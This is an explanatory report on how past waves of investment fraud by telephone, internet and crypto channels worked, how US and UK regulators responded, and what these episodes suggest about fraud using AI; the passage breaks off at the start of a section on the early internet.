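# What past waves of technology-enabled investment fraud predict about AI-enabled fraud

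## How investment fraud works and what regulators can do about it

Investment fraud means taking people's money by lying about an investment. The lie may concern the asset (a mining company with no mine), the return (a guaranteed 5% a month) or the account itself, which may exist only as numbers on a web page. The practice is old, but over the past half-century fraudsters have moved from one means of communication to the next. Rooms full of salespeople sold bad shares by telephone in the 1980s. Message boards and mass email carried false stock tips from the late 1990s, and crypto chat groups and social media followed. Each move brought a burst of cases, followed, usually after a delay, by warnings, lawsuits and new rules from regulators. Fraudsters now also have generative AI, software that produces text, images, speech and video on request, and regulators have begun to warn about it. The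 earlier waves are the best available record of how such episodes tend to go.

### Two business models

The older model is the pump-and-dump. *Avoiding Pump-and-Dump Scams*, a guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, divides it into a setup, a pump and a dump. In the setup, the fraudsters pick a thinly traded stock, often a microcap (a company with a small total share value), and quietly buy much of its public float, the shares that ordinary investors can trade. Modest buying then moves the price because so few shares are left in other hands. In the pump, they promote the stock, perhaps with false news of a contract or a breakthrough. In the dump, once the price has climbed, they sell, sometimes within seconds, and the price collapses on everyone who still holds the shares.

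Suppose a promoter buys 2 million shares at 10 cents and sells them at an average of 60 cents. The $1 million profit comes from people who placed ordinary orders with their own brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, warned in its *Investor Alert* on fraudulent stock promotions that investors can lose money this way without giving the promoter any directly. Their purchases let the promoter sell the shares.

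A fake trading platform is a website or app that shows invented balances and profits while its operators keep the deposits. The SEC (2025) described a typical case when it sued three supposed crypto trading platforms, Morocoin, Berge and Cirkor, and four investment clubs. According to the complaint, the clubs advertised on social media, gathered recruits on WhatsApp and won their trust with tips supposedly generated by AI. They then steered members to the platforms, which falsely claimed to have government licences and offered tokens from companies that did not exist. The SEC alleges that no trading took place and that investors who tried to withdraw money were told to pay a fee first. It puts the total taken at $14 million or more.

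Fake trading platforms predate crypto. An alert from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and other derivatives, described websites selling binary options, contracts that pay out on a yes/no question such as whether a price will rise. Some sites allegedly refused to credit accounts or return funds, and some rigged their software to produce losing trades.

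A pump-and-dump needs a real security, broker and buyers, so it leaves a trail of prices and orders. Some of the victims' money also goes to other traders who happened to sell near the top, whereas the operator of a fake platform keeps every deposit and can keep asking for more. The CFTC (2024) alleged in one case that at least 32 customers had lost at least $3.6 million, an average of roughly $110,000 each.

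### Four steps

Both kinds of scheme have to reach people, win their trust, take their money and cash out. In a pump-and-dump, victims pay by buying shares on the stock exchange, and the fraudsters cash out by selling their own shares. On a fake platform, victims pay by bank or crypto transfer, and the fraudsters cash out by moving the money beyond the reach of a court, as the Morocoin defendants allegedly did through a network of bank accounts and crypto wallets.

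New technology rarely changes all four steps equally. Email made it almost free to reach people but did little to make a stranger believable. Cryptocurrency changed payment because its transfers are hard to reverse. According to *Victim as a Service* (2025), electronic channels made it cheaper to reach people, but some scammers later turned to weeks or months of patient conversation because each victim lost much more. These conversations require many workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an investigation of romance baiting (an online friendship or romance that ends at a fake trading platform), found that about 87% of the workforce handled the early conversations, which are repetitive, scripted and in text. Generative AI is most directly relevant to this step.

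The steps also leave traces in different places. *Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (2026) followed scams through the communication, platform and payment channels that victims described. Messages were the main channel in most types of scam, while investment scams centred more on a platform. People who post about their losses on Reddit are not a random sample, but the pattern fits the Morocoin case, in which chat messages led people to a website.

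### The arithmetic of a contact

A fraudster who contacts strangers spends money on all of them and earns it from a few. Let *c* be the cost of a contact, *p* the chance that the contact yields a victim, and *L* the average loss per victim. The expected profit per contact is then

*pL* − *c*

and the fraud pays only if *p* is greater than *c*/*L*, the break-even rate. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, reached the same rule in other symbols. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote *G* for the net gain from a victim and *C* for the cost of an attempt, and showed that contacting everyone pays when the share of potential victims exceeds *C*/(*G* + *C*). Since the net gain plus the cost equals the gross loss, this is *c*/*L* again. If 1% of people would fall for a scheme, the net gain from each has to be 99 times the cost of an attempt.

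The table applies the rule to a telephone call and an email. All of its figures are invented.

| Invented figures | Telephone call | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a contact (*c*) | $4 | $0.0002 |
| Average loss (*L*) | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Break-even rate (*c*/*L*) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10 million |
| Cost of contacting 10 million people | $40 million | $2,000 |

A fraudster who phones people must find a victim in every 500 calls, which takes a good script and a good list of names, while one who sends emails needs only one victim in 10 million messages.

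However, the email column understates the fraudster's costs. Herley pointed out that the first message costs almost nothing and that the expense begins when somebody answers. If 1,000 of the 10 million recipients reply and each reply takes $20 of someone's time, the total cost rises from $2,000 to $22,000, and the fraudster needs 11 victims instead of one to break even. Herley argues that scammers tell an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune because it drives away people who would waste their time, so those who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

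AI lowers this cost. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire 2026), ten commercial and open models played the seller in a small advance-fee scam, offering "free" furniture with a delivery charge. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each. If the email fraud's cost were 1.5 cents instead of the invented $20, it would again need about one victim in 10 million. The fraudster would also have less reason to tell an absurd story, since talking to doubters would cost almost nothing. The experiment's cost figure is more useful than its success rate. The buyers paid in 61% of conversations, but they were also AI models, instructed to want the furniture, and getting a $70 fee by the third message is very different from persuading someone to move their savings.

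There are few measurements of how often real frauds produce victims. *Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) traced payments to crypto giveaway scams, close relatives of investment fraud in which a fake celebrity promises to double any coins sent. About 4 in every 100,000 views of a scam livestream produced a victim, as did about 1 in every 1,000 scam tweets. The paper cites an estimate of 0.00001% for pharmaceutical spam, or one sale per 10 million emails. The livestream victims lost a little under $5,000 on average, so a view was worth around 19 cents to the scammers, enough to make a good deal of advertising affordable. However, just 20 of the 638 livestream payments supplied half the money. The study could match payments to livestreams only by their timing, so these rates are approximate.

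The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as building a website or buying shares for a pump-and-dump, and the risk of prison. Regulators can target these as well as *p*, *L* and *c*.

### The tools

| Tool | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Investor alert | Warns the public about a type of fraud or a named firm | Binds nobody, and helps only those who see it |
| Trading suspension | Halts trading in a security, for up to ten business days under an SEC order | Does nothing to a platform with no real trading |
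| Civil suit, asset freeze | Asks a court to stop the scheme, lock accounts, take back profits and impose penalties | Comes too late if the money has gone abroad |
| Industry bar | Shuts a person out of licensed firms | Means little to someone who never had a licence |
| Criminal prosecution | Threatens prison | Needs a defendant whom police can find and arrest |
| Disclosure rule | Makes brokers or promoters reveal risks, prices or payments | Dishonest promoters ignore it |
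| Gatekeeper duty | Makes a business that the fraud must pass through check, block or refund | Burdens honest customers, and fraud can seek out an exempt business |

In the US, the SEC, the CFTC, FINRA (until 2007 the National Association of Securities Dealers, or NASD), the state securities regulators and the Justice Department share these tools. The Justice Department brings the federal criminal cases. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds most of these tools in the UK, as does the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) in Australia.

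Regulators issue alerts to lower *p*, and can do so quickly and at little expense because alerts have no legal force. A trading suspension disrupts the dump by leaving the promoter with shares he cannot sell. Trading can remain halted after the suspension order ends, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* documented for a recent group of foreign companies. The SEC had to sue Morocoin and the other defendants instead, seeking permanent injunctions, civil penalties and, from the platforms, repayment of the gains with interest.

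Gatekeeper duties affect several terms at once. A telephone carrier that blocks suspect calls raises the cost of each call that gets through, and a bank that delays a large transfer can cut *L*. These duties are appealing because there are few gatekeepers. Liu and colleagues found that 58% of payments to the giveaway scams came from centralised crypto exchanges, the companies where most newcomers buy coins, and suggested that exchanges warn customers before large transfers. They doubted that scammers could influence which exchange a victim uses.

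Private action can also make fraud less profitable. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) simulated scambaiting, in which volunteers or programs pose as victims to waste a scammer's time. Scammers' average earnings turned negative once between 55% and 60% of their contacts were decoys. The threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions, and such a high share of decoys seems unlikely in practice.

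### Lag and displacement

Lag is the time from a fraud's first documented use of a channel to the official response. The response needs separate dates for the first alert, the first enforcement case, and the first dedicated rule or unit, because an agency may publish a warning within months but take a decade to write a rule. The starting date is less reliable, because the earliest documented use of a channel is often the first enforcement case itself. The lag to enforcement then appears to be zero, even though the fraud had been running for years.

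Lag also differs from the time one case takes. The Morocoin clubs were operating by January 2024 and, according to the SEC, ran for about a year. The SEC sued in December 2025, nearly two years after the clubs were known to be operating, even though regulators already knew the channel well.

Displacement, the move of fraud to another product, channel or country after a control takes effect, is hard to prove. The SEC Historical Society's *The Enforcement Division* recounts how fraud in penny stocks (broadly, US shares priced under $5 and not listed on Nasdaq or an exchange) surged in the late 1980s, subsided briefly after new rules for brokers, and grew again on the internet in the late 1990s. The rules may have pushed it there, though the internet and a stock bubble would have attracted fraudsters anyway. FINRA has likewise seen promoters move from cold calls to encrypted chats, and from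 over-the-counter microcaps towards low-priced stocks on national exchanges, without tying either move to a particular control. Good evidence of displacement would show the old form of fraud falling soon after a control takes effect while the new one rises, ideally among the same people.

### Why complaint counts mislead

Counting complaints is the obvious way to measure a wave of fraud or the effect of a rule, but a rise in reported losses doesn't necessarily mean that fraud grew by the same amount. The largest US collection of complaints belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Consumers reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than a year earlier, according to FTC figures in *Send to which account?* (2025).

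Most victims never complain to an authority. In FTC surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017, victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of instances, but to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints) in only 4.8% (Anderson, 2021, *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*). At that rate, each complaint represents about 21 victims. According to *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud*, victims usually don't report fraud because they think it will make no difference, do not know where to report it, or feel embarrassed.

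Scaling up reported losses to estimate total losses is risky, because people who lose $100,000 may report more often than people who lose $50. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimated their actual losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*.

Surveys identify more victims, but they have their own problems. In a survey reported in InvestmentNews' *Financial fraud is rampant but most people can't spot it*, 11% of respondents had lost money to specific kinds of scheme, but only 4% would call themselves victims. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Scope of the Problem* (2016) adds that estimates vary with the definition of fraud, the period covered and the wording of the question.

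Reporting also changes for reasons unrelated to the amount of fraud. When the FTC redesigned its complaint website, completed online complaints rose 28% in the following month, although the number of visitors did not. Publicity can also increase reporting, since a warning tells victims that they have been cheated and where to complain. *Raising public awareness of consumer fraud in Australia* examined whether a 2007 awareness campaign affected official reports. A rise in complaints after an alert may therefore reflect more fraud, more awareness, or both. Where they exist, court cases, payment records and surveys that repeat the same questions are better guides to the amount of fraud.

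### AI-enabled and AI-themed fraud

The term "AI fraud" covers two kinds of fraud. AI-enabled fraud uses AI as a tool, for example to write messages, clone a voice or make a deepfake (video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not). AI-themed fraud sells a supposed AI product or trading system, whether or not any AI is involved. FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, a joint warning with the SEC and the association of state and provincial regulators, has separate sections on unregistered platforms that claim their AI systems cannot lose and on cloned voices and fake videos of chief executives.

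A scheme can be both AI-themed and AI-enabled, as when a deepfake of a celebrity recommends an AI trading robot. The Morocoin clubs, which offered supposedly AI-generated tips, were AI-themed by the SEC's account, but the SEC does not allege that they used AI to deceive anyone. Theme matters to the trust step, and there is plenty of precedent for it. The SEC had earlier issued alerts about stock scams built on Ebola and marijuana. AI-enabled fraud is harder to predict from the past because AI can both lower the cost of a contact and raise its chance of success. A sharp increase in cases that mention AI could consist largely of old schemes with a fashionable subject, so counts that mix the two kinds are weak evidence of what the technology has changed.

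## Telephone boiler rooms and the US penny stock rules

The 1980s wave of telephone investment fraud is unusual because US regulators recorded the number of firms, their income and the complaints against them before and after the rules changed. The first new rule took effect in 1990, and by 1992 these numbers had fallen sharply. It is harder to establish how much of the fall the rules caused and where the fraud went afterwards.

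A boiler room is an office of salespeople who use scripts and pressure to sell bad investments by telephone. In the US its usual product was the penny stock, a cheap speculative share. The main account of the period is *Regulatory Actions to Reduce Potential for Fraud and Abuse* (1993), a study that Congress ordered from its audit agency, the General Accounting Office. Penny stocks go back at least to the Colorado gold boom of the 1880s, and in the 1950s people bought worthless uranium shares in the coffee shops of Salt Lake City. Until about 1983 the trade stayed mostly around Denver, Salt Lake City and Spokane. Then computers, fax machines, toll-free numbers and lists of potential investors became widely available, which let brokers sell to the whole country. In 1988 regulators in 49 of the 50 states received complaints about penny stocks.

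### How a boiler room made money

The business began with shares that cost almost nothing. In the typical scheme GAO describes, promoters used a shell company with few assets, no revenue and no product. Accomplices bought its first issue of shares and sold them to a colluding broker. The broker acted as market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell a security for its own account, and passed the shares among friends and relatives at higher and higher prices, which made the stock look active and successful to outsiders. In his 1997 Senate testimony, *Fraud in the "Micro Cap" Market*, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt used the term "house stocks" for shares in which a firm makes the market or holds a large inventory.

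The salespeople phoned strangers and read from scripts. They might claim that a company had made a medical breakthrough, and they pressed for a decision before the call ended. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Seeks Tougher Rules to Protect Small Investors in Penny Stocks* reports that Charles Harper, who ran the SEC's Miami office, told the commission that sales managers sometimes rattled a stapler near the telephone to imitate a ticker tape. The salesman would then say orders were arriving from Japan and Germany.

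Some callers first sold shares in a respectable company, then moved the customer's money into other stocks. Emile Murnan, a retired salesman aged 78, gave an example in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Fraud in the Micro-Capital Markets Including Penny Stock Fraud* (1997), the record of the hearing at which Levitt testified. In January 1997 a New York broker sold him $6,040 of shares in Callaway Golf, a company he knew. Within two weeks the broker had sold the shares without his permission and bought two other stocks, largely with money borrowed against his account. By April he had $292 left. After writing to four regulators and hiring a lawyer, he recovered his losses, minus the lawyer's fee.

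The firm earned its money on the markup, the gap between what it paid for the shares and what it charged the customer. Because it sold shares it already owned, it could hide this profit in the price. If it bought at $1 and sold at $1.33, a customer who sold the shares the same day at $1 would lose about a quarter of the money. NASD, FINRA's predecessor, generally treated a markup above 5% as excessive.

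Before 1990, the only quotations for most penny stocks were in the "pink sheets", a daily printed list that went mainly to brokers and was often out of date. Nobody published the prices or volumes of actual trades. An investor who wanted to know what a share was worth had to ask the salesman who had recommended it.

Sell orders were the main threat to the scheme because each one forced the firm to spend its own cash or find another buyer. Salespeople therefore stalled, talked customers into keeping their shares or stopped answering the telephone. Levitt called this a "no net sales" policy. When the shares reached a price the promoters had chosen in advance, the market maker stopped taking sell orders, and anyone still holding shares was stuck with them.

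A boiler room could spread the cost of finding a customer over repeated sales to the same person. Helen Sprecher, aged 85, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that she and her husband had saved about $100,000 from running a grocery store. Their account fell from around $98,000 in 1991 to $2,300 in 1997, after passing through three brokers at three firms. She had trusted the first broker because the account statements came from Morgan Stanley, but he worked for a tiny firm that used Morgan Stanley to process its trades.

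### The response, 1988 to 1993

The SEC formed a Penny Stock Task Force in 1988, a few years after the boiler rooms had spread beyond their home cities. That year the SEC's Miami office, NASD and Florida's securities regulator organised a local task force. The Miami office had found violations at 16 of the 19 penny stock brokers it examined.

In February 1989 the SEC voted 5–0 to propose a rule on telephone sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Less Greed, More Heed Is Best Way of Avoiding Stock Fraud* reported that the SEC had also warned the public of three danger signs: an unsolicited call promising quick profits, pressure to buy at once, and a broker who resists a customer's wish to sell for cash. Joseph Goldstein, the head of the task force, had by then received "buckets" of letters from victims.

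The SEC adopted the rule, officially Rule 15c2-6, later in 1989, and it took effect in January 1990. It became known as the cold call rule. Before recommending a penny stock to a new customer, a broker had to ask about the customer's finances and investment experience and decide whether such a risky stock was suitable. The broker had to put this decision in writing and get a copy signed by the customer. For each of the first three purchases, the customer also had to sign an agreement naming the stock and the number of shares.

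The rule targeted the boiler room's main technique, getting investors to decide during the call. Richard Ketchum, the SEC's head of market regulation, said the aim was to let investors make "careful and unhurried" decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times. The required paperwork delayed the sale and gave examiners records to inspect. To protect honest small companies that needed to raise money, the SEC kept the rule narrow. The rule did not apply to established customers, or to shares on Nasdaq, the larger electronic market that NASD also ran.

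Enforcement increased at the same time. The SEC brought 86 penny stock cases in 1990, or 28% of its enforcement actions that year. It also carried out 188 examinations with NASD and Florida's regulator to see whether brokers were following the rule. Most were complying or trying to, but the examiners found a significant number of violations.

Congress went further on 15 October 1990, when it passed the *Securities Enforcement Remedies and Penny Stock Reform Act of 1990*. It had concluded that penny stock investors lacked adequate information about prices, trading volumes and the companies themselves, and that people whom regulators had banned from the industry were coming back as "promoters" and "consultants". The Act let the SEC punish those people too. It also told the SEC to make brokers disclose, before a trade:

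- the risks of the penny stock market;
- the prices at which dealers would buy and sell the share;
- how many shares those prices applied to;
- what the firm and the salesperson would earn from the trade.

Brokers also had to send a monthly statement of what the customer's penny stocks were worth. Disclosing the number of shares a quote covered matters because a dealer can quote an attractive price that is good for only a few hundred shares. Disclosing the broker's compensation was meant to expose the hidden markup. The SEC did not adopt the detailed rules until April 1992, and most of the disclosures became compulsory only in January 1993.

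The Act also called for an automated price system, which NASD was already building. The OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic replacement for the pink sheets, opened as a pilot in 1990 and carried about 4,100 stocks by June 1992. Only NASD's member firms could subscribe, so customers still depended on brokers for prices. Automation did more for surveillance. Brokers had been reporting their highest and lowest prices and total volume each day since 1988, and in 1991 NASD's computers flagged about 3,460 unusual movements a month. Staff completed 1,142 reviews in the first ten months of that year, but only 26 led to an investigation elsewhere in NASD or by another regulator. GAO expected reports of each trade, due in 1993, to give investigators better evidence.

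The last piece was a toll-free number that investors could call to ask about a broker's disciplinary record. It opened in October 1991 and took 27,160 calls in its first seven months. NASD mailed 7,902 disciplinary histories in response, so nearly three calls in ten concerned a firm or salesperson with a record. Callers probably had a reason to be suspicious, so that proportion is a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

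The line also omitted arbitration awards, the sums that brokers had to pay after customers won private hearings against them. A caller could be told that a broker had no reportable record even though several customers had already won money from him. NASD's board agreed to add the awards in January 1993. By the time of GAO's follow-up study, *SEC Enforcement* (1998), the service also covered pending complaints and was available online.

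### What the counts showed

The figures that GAO collected from the SEC show a smaller industry and far fewer complaints.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers dealing in penny stocks | 324 (autumn 1988) | 165 (mid-1992) | −49% |
| Their total capital | $583 million | $240 million | −59% |
| Their quarterly trading gains and commissions | $258 million | $162 million | −37% |
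| Complaints to the SEC about them | 3,863 (1989) | 822 (1991) | −79% |

From 1988 to 1991 NASD expelled 29 penny stock firms, barred 74 people from the industry and suspended 98 others. It also imposed $18.4 million in fines and ordered firms to return $4.3 million in excess profits to investors. In 1989 an association of state regulators estimated losses from penny stock fraud and abuse at $2 billion a year. Even if that rough estimate was several times too high, four years of NASD fines and repayments came to only a small fraction of one year's losses. Expulsion probably mattered more than the fines, because a firm without a licence could not legally go on selling shares.

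The regulators attributed the decline to new regulations, more enforcement, publicity about penny stock fraud and a general fall in stock market activity in 1989 and 1990. The fall in market activity is a serious alternative explanation to the rules. When prices are flat or falling, people are less likely to believe a stranger who promises to double their money, and fewer of them have recent profits to invest.

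The cold call rule took effect between the 1989 and 1991 complaint counts, so it could have contributed to the fall. The disclosures of prices and pay could not have, because they became compulsory after the period in the table. Publicity in 1989 may also have encouraged people to complain about losses from earlier years, which would make the 1989 count unusually high. Complaints fell faster than the brokers' income, which suggests that a drop in trading does not fully explain the fall. But the two series cover different dates, and the income includes trades in other over-the-counter shares.

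Complaints had also stopped falling. The SEC received 269 penny stock complaints in the first four months of its 1992 financial year, about the same rate as in 1991.

Later evidence supports the rules more strongly. In 1993, with the market rising again, the SEC, NASD and state regulators examined 129 brokers for compliance with the penny stock rules. Levitt reported that only 14 examinations found violations serious enough for regulators to consider action, and that trading in the shares covered by the rules had generally diminished. If a weak market had been the main reason for the earlier fall, the old business should have recovered with the market. Fraud in small stocks returned on a large scale in the mid-1990s, but much of it was in shares the rules did not cover.

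The system that produced these results also had large gaps. In 1989 seven of the ten members of NASD's disciplinary committee for the Denver district came from penny stock firms, so the FBI would not share information with the district office. Between 1988 and 1990 the Denver office examined none of the 80 penny stock branches in its area, although law enforcement officials said fraud often involved branch offices. GAO also estimated that three NASD districts closed 87% of customer complaints without action, generally because it was the customer's word against the broker's.

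### Moving past the $5 line

The gap came from the legal definition of a penny stock. The Act treats every share as a penny stock unless it trades on Nasdaq or a qualifying stock exchange, a registered investment fund issues it, or it passes one of the SEC's tests. The best-known test is a price of $5 or more. A share also passes if the company has net tangible assets of more than $2 million ($5 million if the company is less than three years old) or average revenue of at least $6 million over three years.

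Levitt gave three reasons for choosing a $5 threshold. The SEC thought that higher-priced shares were harder to manipulate, a simplified state registration form for small companies already used $5, and the threshold seemed unlikely to stop honest small businesses from raising money. The first reason turned out to be too optimistic, because a promoter who controls nearly all of a company's shares can ask $6 for them as easily as $3.

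Officials told GAO during its study that issuers were already using phony financial information to price shares just above $5. In 1997 Levitt told the Senate that the rules and the Bulletin Board had "by and large" curbed certain abuses below that price, but that promoters and brokers had adjusted. The SEC was now seeing more fraud in shares priced at $5 or more and in mostly low-priced shares on Nasdaq.

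A Nasdaq listing could be part of the fraud. The SEC alleged that Comparator Systems, which claimed to own fingerprint technology, had falsified its accounts, allowing it to stay on Nasdaq and avoid the penny stock rules even though its shares sold for a few cents. In 1996, internet promotion drove the share price from 6 cents to $1.88 in three days before the SEC suspended trading.

This is better evidence of displacement than most waves of fraud provide. The old form of fraud fell after a control took effect, and a new form using the same methods appeared just outside the control's limits. But the evidence lacks a count of fraud in shares priced above $5 before and after 1990. The stock market was also booming, and Levitt expected more fraud in a rising market. Complaints to the SEC about cold calling rose from 265 in 1995 to 427 in 1996, but public interest in shares was rising too.

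The total cost of the new wave is equally uncertain. At the hearing before the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, senators cited a newspaper estimate of $6 billion a year, three times the 1980s figure. Levitt said the newspaper's number probably came from taking the states' old estimate and assuming fraud had grown in line with the market. He had not seen a study he considered reliable.

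The SEC's staff considered raising the $5 limit, and in August 1997 the SEC approved stricter standards for joining Nasdaq. The SEC also pressed for clearing brokers, the larger firms that settle trades and keep records for small ones, to take more responsibility. A small broker could open with as little as $5,000 in capital by relying on such a firm. The New York Stock Exchange's board had approved a rule requiring clearing brokers to pass customer complaints to the small firm's regulator. The rule would have helped in cases like the Sprechers', where a famous name on the paperwork had made an unknown broker seem safe.

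Brokers also moved into other industries. GAO had recommended measures to stop those with bad records from moving into banking and insurance. Banking regulators proposed in 1996 that banks report the brokers they hired to NASD's database, but two years later they had not finished the rule, so no record of such moves existed. Boiler rooms also became smaller. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Turns Up the Pressure on Boiler Rooms* (1999) reported that California's enforcement chief thought his state had about 300, many of them made up of telemarketers working from home with scripts and customer lists from a small central office. NASD had begun to require firms that used telemarketers to notify it before they expanded their sales force. An official in New York said that many operators opened another shop under a different name.

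### Stratton Oakmont

Stratton Oakmont, a licensed boiler room on Long Island, New York, survived for seven years even though regulators knew about it. It accumulated 12 disciplinary cases, the first in June 1989, before the cold call rule took effect.

In March 1994 Stratton settled a civil case with the SEC for $2.5 million. The SEC also brought in an independent consultant, and the firm had to tape its calls. *SEC v. Stratton Oakmont, Inc* (1995), a ruling of the federal district court in Washington, records that the two sides were in court over the settlement order less than a year later.

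The tapes did not stop the abuses, but they preserved evidence of them. In early 1995 a California doctor named Clark Gardner asked his Stratton broker 23 times to sell one stock, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Panel Awards Record Amount In Stratton Case*. The broker kept steering him towards holding it. *Former Stratton Execs Fined 10M* reported that Gardner, a former officer, eventually spelled out the word "sell" and called it "a military command". Because there was a recording, the dispute did not come down to his word against the broker's, and an arbitration panel awarded Gardner $10 million in punitive damages against four former executives. A lawyer for one of them said the men would probably be unable to pay.

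The case that finally closed the firm concerned a small chain of karate schools. In October 1993 Stratton sold the public 2.07 million units in Master Glazier's Karate International at $4 each. A unit combined one share with two warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Applications of Steven P. Sanders* (1998), its ruling on an appeal by Stratton's president and head trader, sets out what happened:

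1. Stratton placed 78% of the units with its own customers.
2. When open trading began, it bought more than 300,000 units back from customers of its president, Daniel Porush, for about $5 each.
3. Within five minutes it bought another 360,000 from two firms that had helped to sell the issue. Stratton and its customers now held over 95% of the units.
4. It split most of the units in its inventory into shares and warrants, and sold the warrants to the public at markups of up to 33%.

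The excessive markups came to $416,528 on 158 trades within a month, or about $2,600 a trade. Stratton's executives argued that other dealers were also trading the units, so the market had set the price. The SEC replied that a firm with so much of the supply could set prices as it liked. The executives also pointed out that NASD had examined the firm at the time and found nothing wrong with its pricing. The SEC held that a broker could not shift its responsibility onto its regulators. That is legally sound, but the NASD examination also shows how much an examiner could miss when the broker controlled the prices.

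NASD expelled Stratton three years after these trades. In October 1996 it accused the firm of fraud in five other share issues, while Stratton was struggling to pay a $15.5 million settlement with New York regulators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASD Accuses Stratton Oakmont of Fraud*. NASD closed the firm on 5 December 1996 and barred Porush from the industry. In 1999 Porush and the firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

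Customers recovered very little in the first two years. Newsday's *Many Unhappy Returns* reported that more than 3,000 people had claimed an estimated $130 million from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a broker-financed fund that helps customers of failed firms. SIPC had paid nine of them a total of $400,000 and rejected 2,850 claims, and its lawyers expected to approve another 40 to 50. The legal work had cost about $3 million, over seven times what customers had received.

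Most claims failed because SIPC replaces cash and shares that go missing when a broker collapses, but does not cover a fall in the shares' value, even when the broker caused it by lying. The only fraud it covered was unauthorised trading, and customers had to prove they had complained in writing within 90 days. About 720 people said they had lost money through unauthorised trades. The Dequines, a couple in their eighties, had complained at once about trades that cost them nearly $252,000, but SIPC's rules entitled them only to the return of their original shares, which were by then almost worthless. SIPC sent about 1,700 other customers to Stratton's clearing broker to collect $14 million in assets still in their accounts, often a fraction of what they had lost.

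The firm had little left to seize. Stratton's bankruptcy filing listed $5.5 million, but SIPC found only about $100,000 in property, and the tax authorities were claiming $10 million. SIPC sued the former owners and their wives for $50 million that it said they had taken out of the firm. The money was gone long before the firm was expelled. Some of the brokers had also left by then, and Newsday found that former Stratton staff had continued the same practices at other firms.

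### Limits on calling, and calls from abroad

The penny stock rules dealt with what brokers sold, while the calls themselves came under a separate law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Congress passed it in 1991, mainly in response to the growth of unwanted sales calls. Rules under the Act limit the hours when companies may call people at home and require telemarketers to keep do-not-call lists of people who have asked them to stop. The Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the Act, has since applied it to calls with AI-generated voices.

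The Act gave limited protection against boiler rooms. A salesman who called at a permitted hour could lie about a stock without breaking any of the calling rules. Each firm kept its own list, so a person who told one boiler room to stop could still hear from others. Many brokers also ignored the rules. According to Levitt, regulators who inspected small and medium-sized firms for a 1996 report found that almost half of the branches that made cold calls were breaking federal calling rules. When he asked investors at his meetings whether an abusive caller had woken them early or disturbed them late, he estimated that three-quarters raised their hands. In September 1997 the SEC and state regulators released a leaflet for investors, the *Cold Calling Alert*.

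All these measures depended on regulators being able to reach the caller. Regulators could revoke Stratton's licence and inspect its office, and the SEC could order it to tape its telephone calls. The boiler rooms that troubled Britain in the 2000s often had no licence, office or telephones in the country. They rang British investors from Spain and other countries, sold them worthless or non-existent shares, and had never applied for permission to do business in the UK.

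British law already prohibited this, since a firm needs authorisation to sell investments to the public. But the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, could not withdraw authorisation from a firm that had never had it. It could publish the names of unauthorised callers, pursue their helpers in Britain and ask foreign authorities to act. Victims also had less protection, because the UK's compensation scheme covers customers of authorised firms. The US had some of the same problems. By the early 1990s about a fifth of the SEC's penny stock investigations already involved foreign countries, GAO reported, at a time when a fraudster abroad still had to pay for every call.

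## Message boards, online newsletters and the SEC's first internet unit

From about 1995, fraudsters could reach investors without paying for a boiler room. In his Senate testimony, *Securities Fraud on the Internet*, SEC enforcement director Walker (1999) described how a few keystrokes could spread a false story through websites, message boards and mass email.

Investors could also act on a tip without speaking to a broker. GAO's *Securities Fraud* (1999), testimony to the same Senate subcommittee, cited an industry study in which 22% of individual investors' trades took place online in the first half of 1998, compared with almost none in 1995. Online trading weakened the penny stock rules because the cold call rule applied when a broker recommended a share. An anonymous poster was not a broker, and an online broker who carried out a customer's order had not recommended the share.

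### Newsletters that hid their payment

Online newsletters looked like independent research, but many of their publishers took money from the companies they praised. National Investors Council, a one-man business in California, charged companies $900 a month to appear in its newsletter, with a three-month minimum.

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 already made it illegal to promote a security in return for pay from the company, an underwriter or a dealer without disclosing the nature, source and amount of the payment. Some publishers tried to comply by saying that they "may receive compensation" from some of the featured companies. Walker considered this misleading because typically every company had paid.

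Some publishers also sold their own shares as soon as their recommendation raised the price, a practice called scalping. StocksToWatch.com had more than 200,000 subscribers. The SEC alleged that on 21 April 1998 the site recommended a stock trading at 96 cents and predicted a price of $20 within 18 months. Two days later the stock reached $3.13 and the publisher began to sell, making over $570,000 by July.

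Websites made impersonation easier too. In May 1997 someone copied the site of a licensed online broker in California, slightly altered the broker's name, address and telephone number, and persuaded foreign investors to send money. The scheme ran for about ten months, and then the fraudster copied another firm's site. GAO regarded this as one of the few internet frauds that were new.

### From the first case to the first sweep

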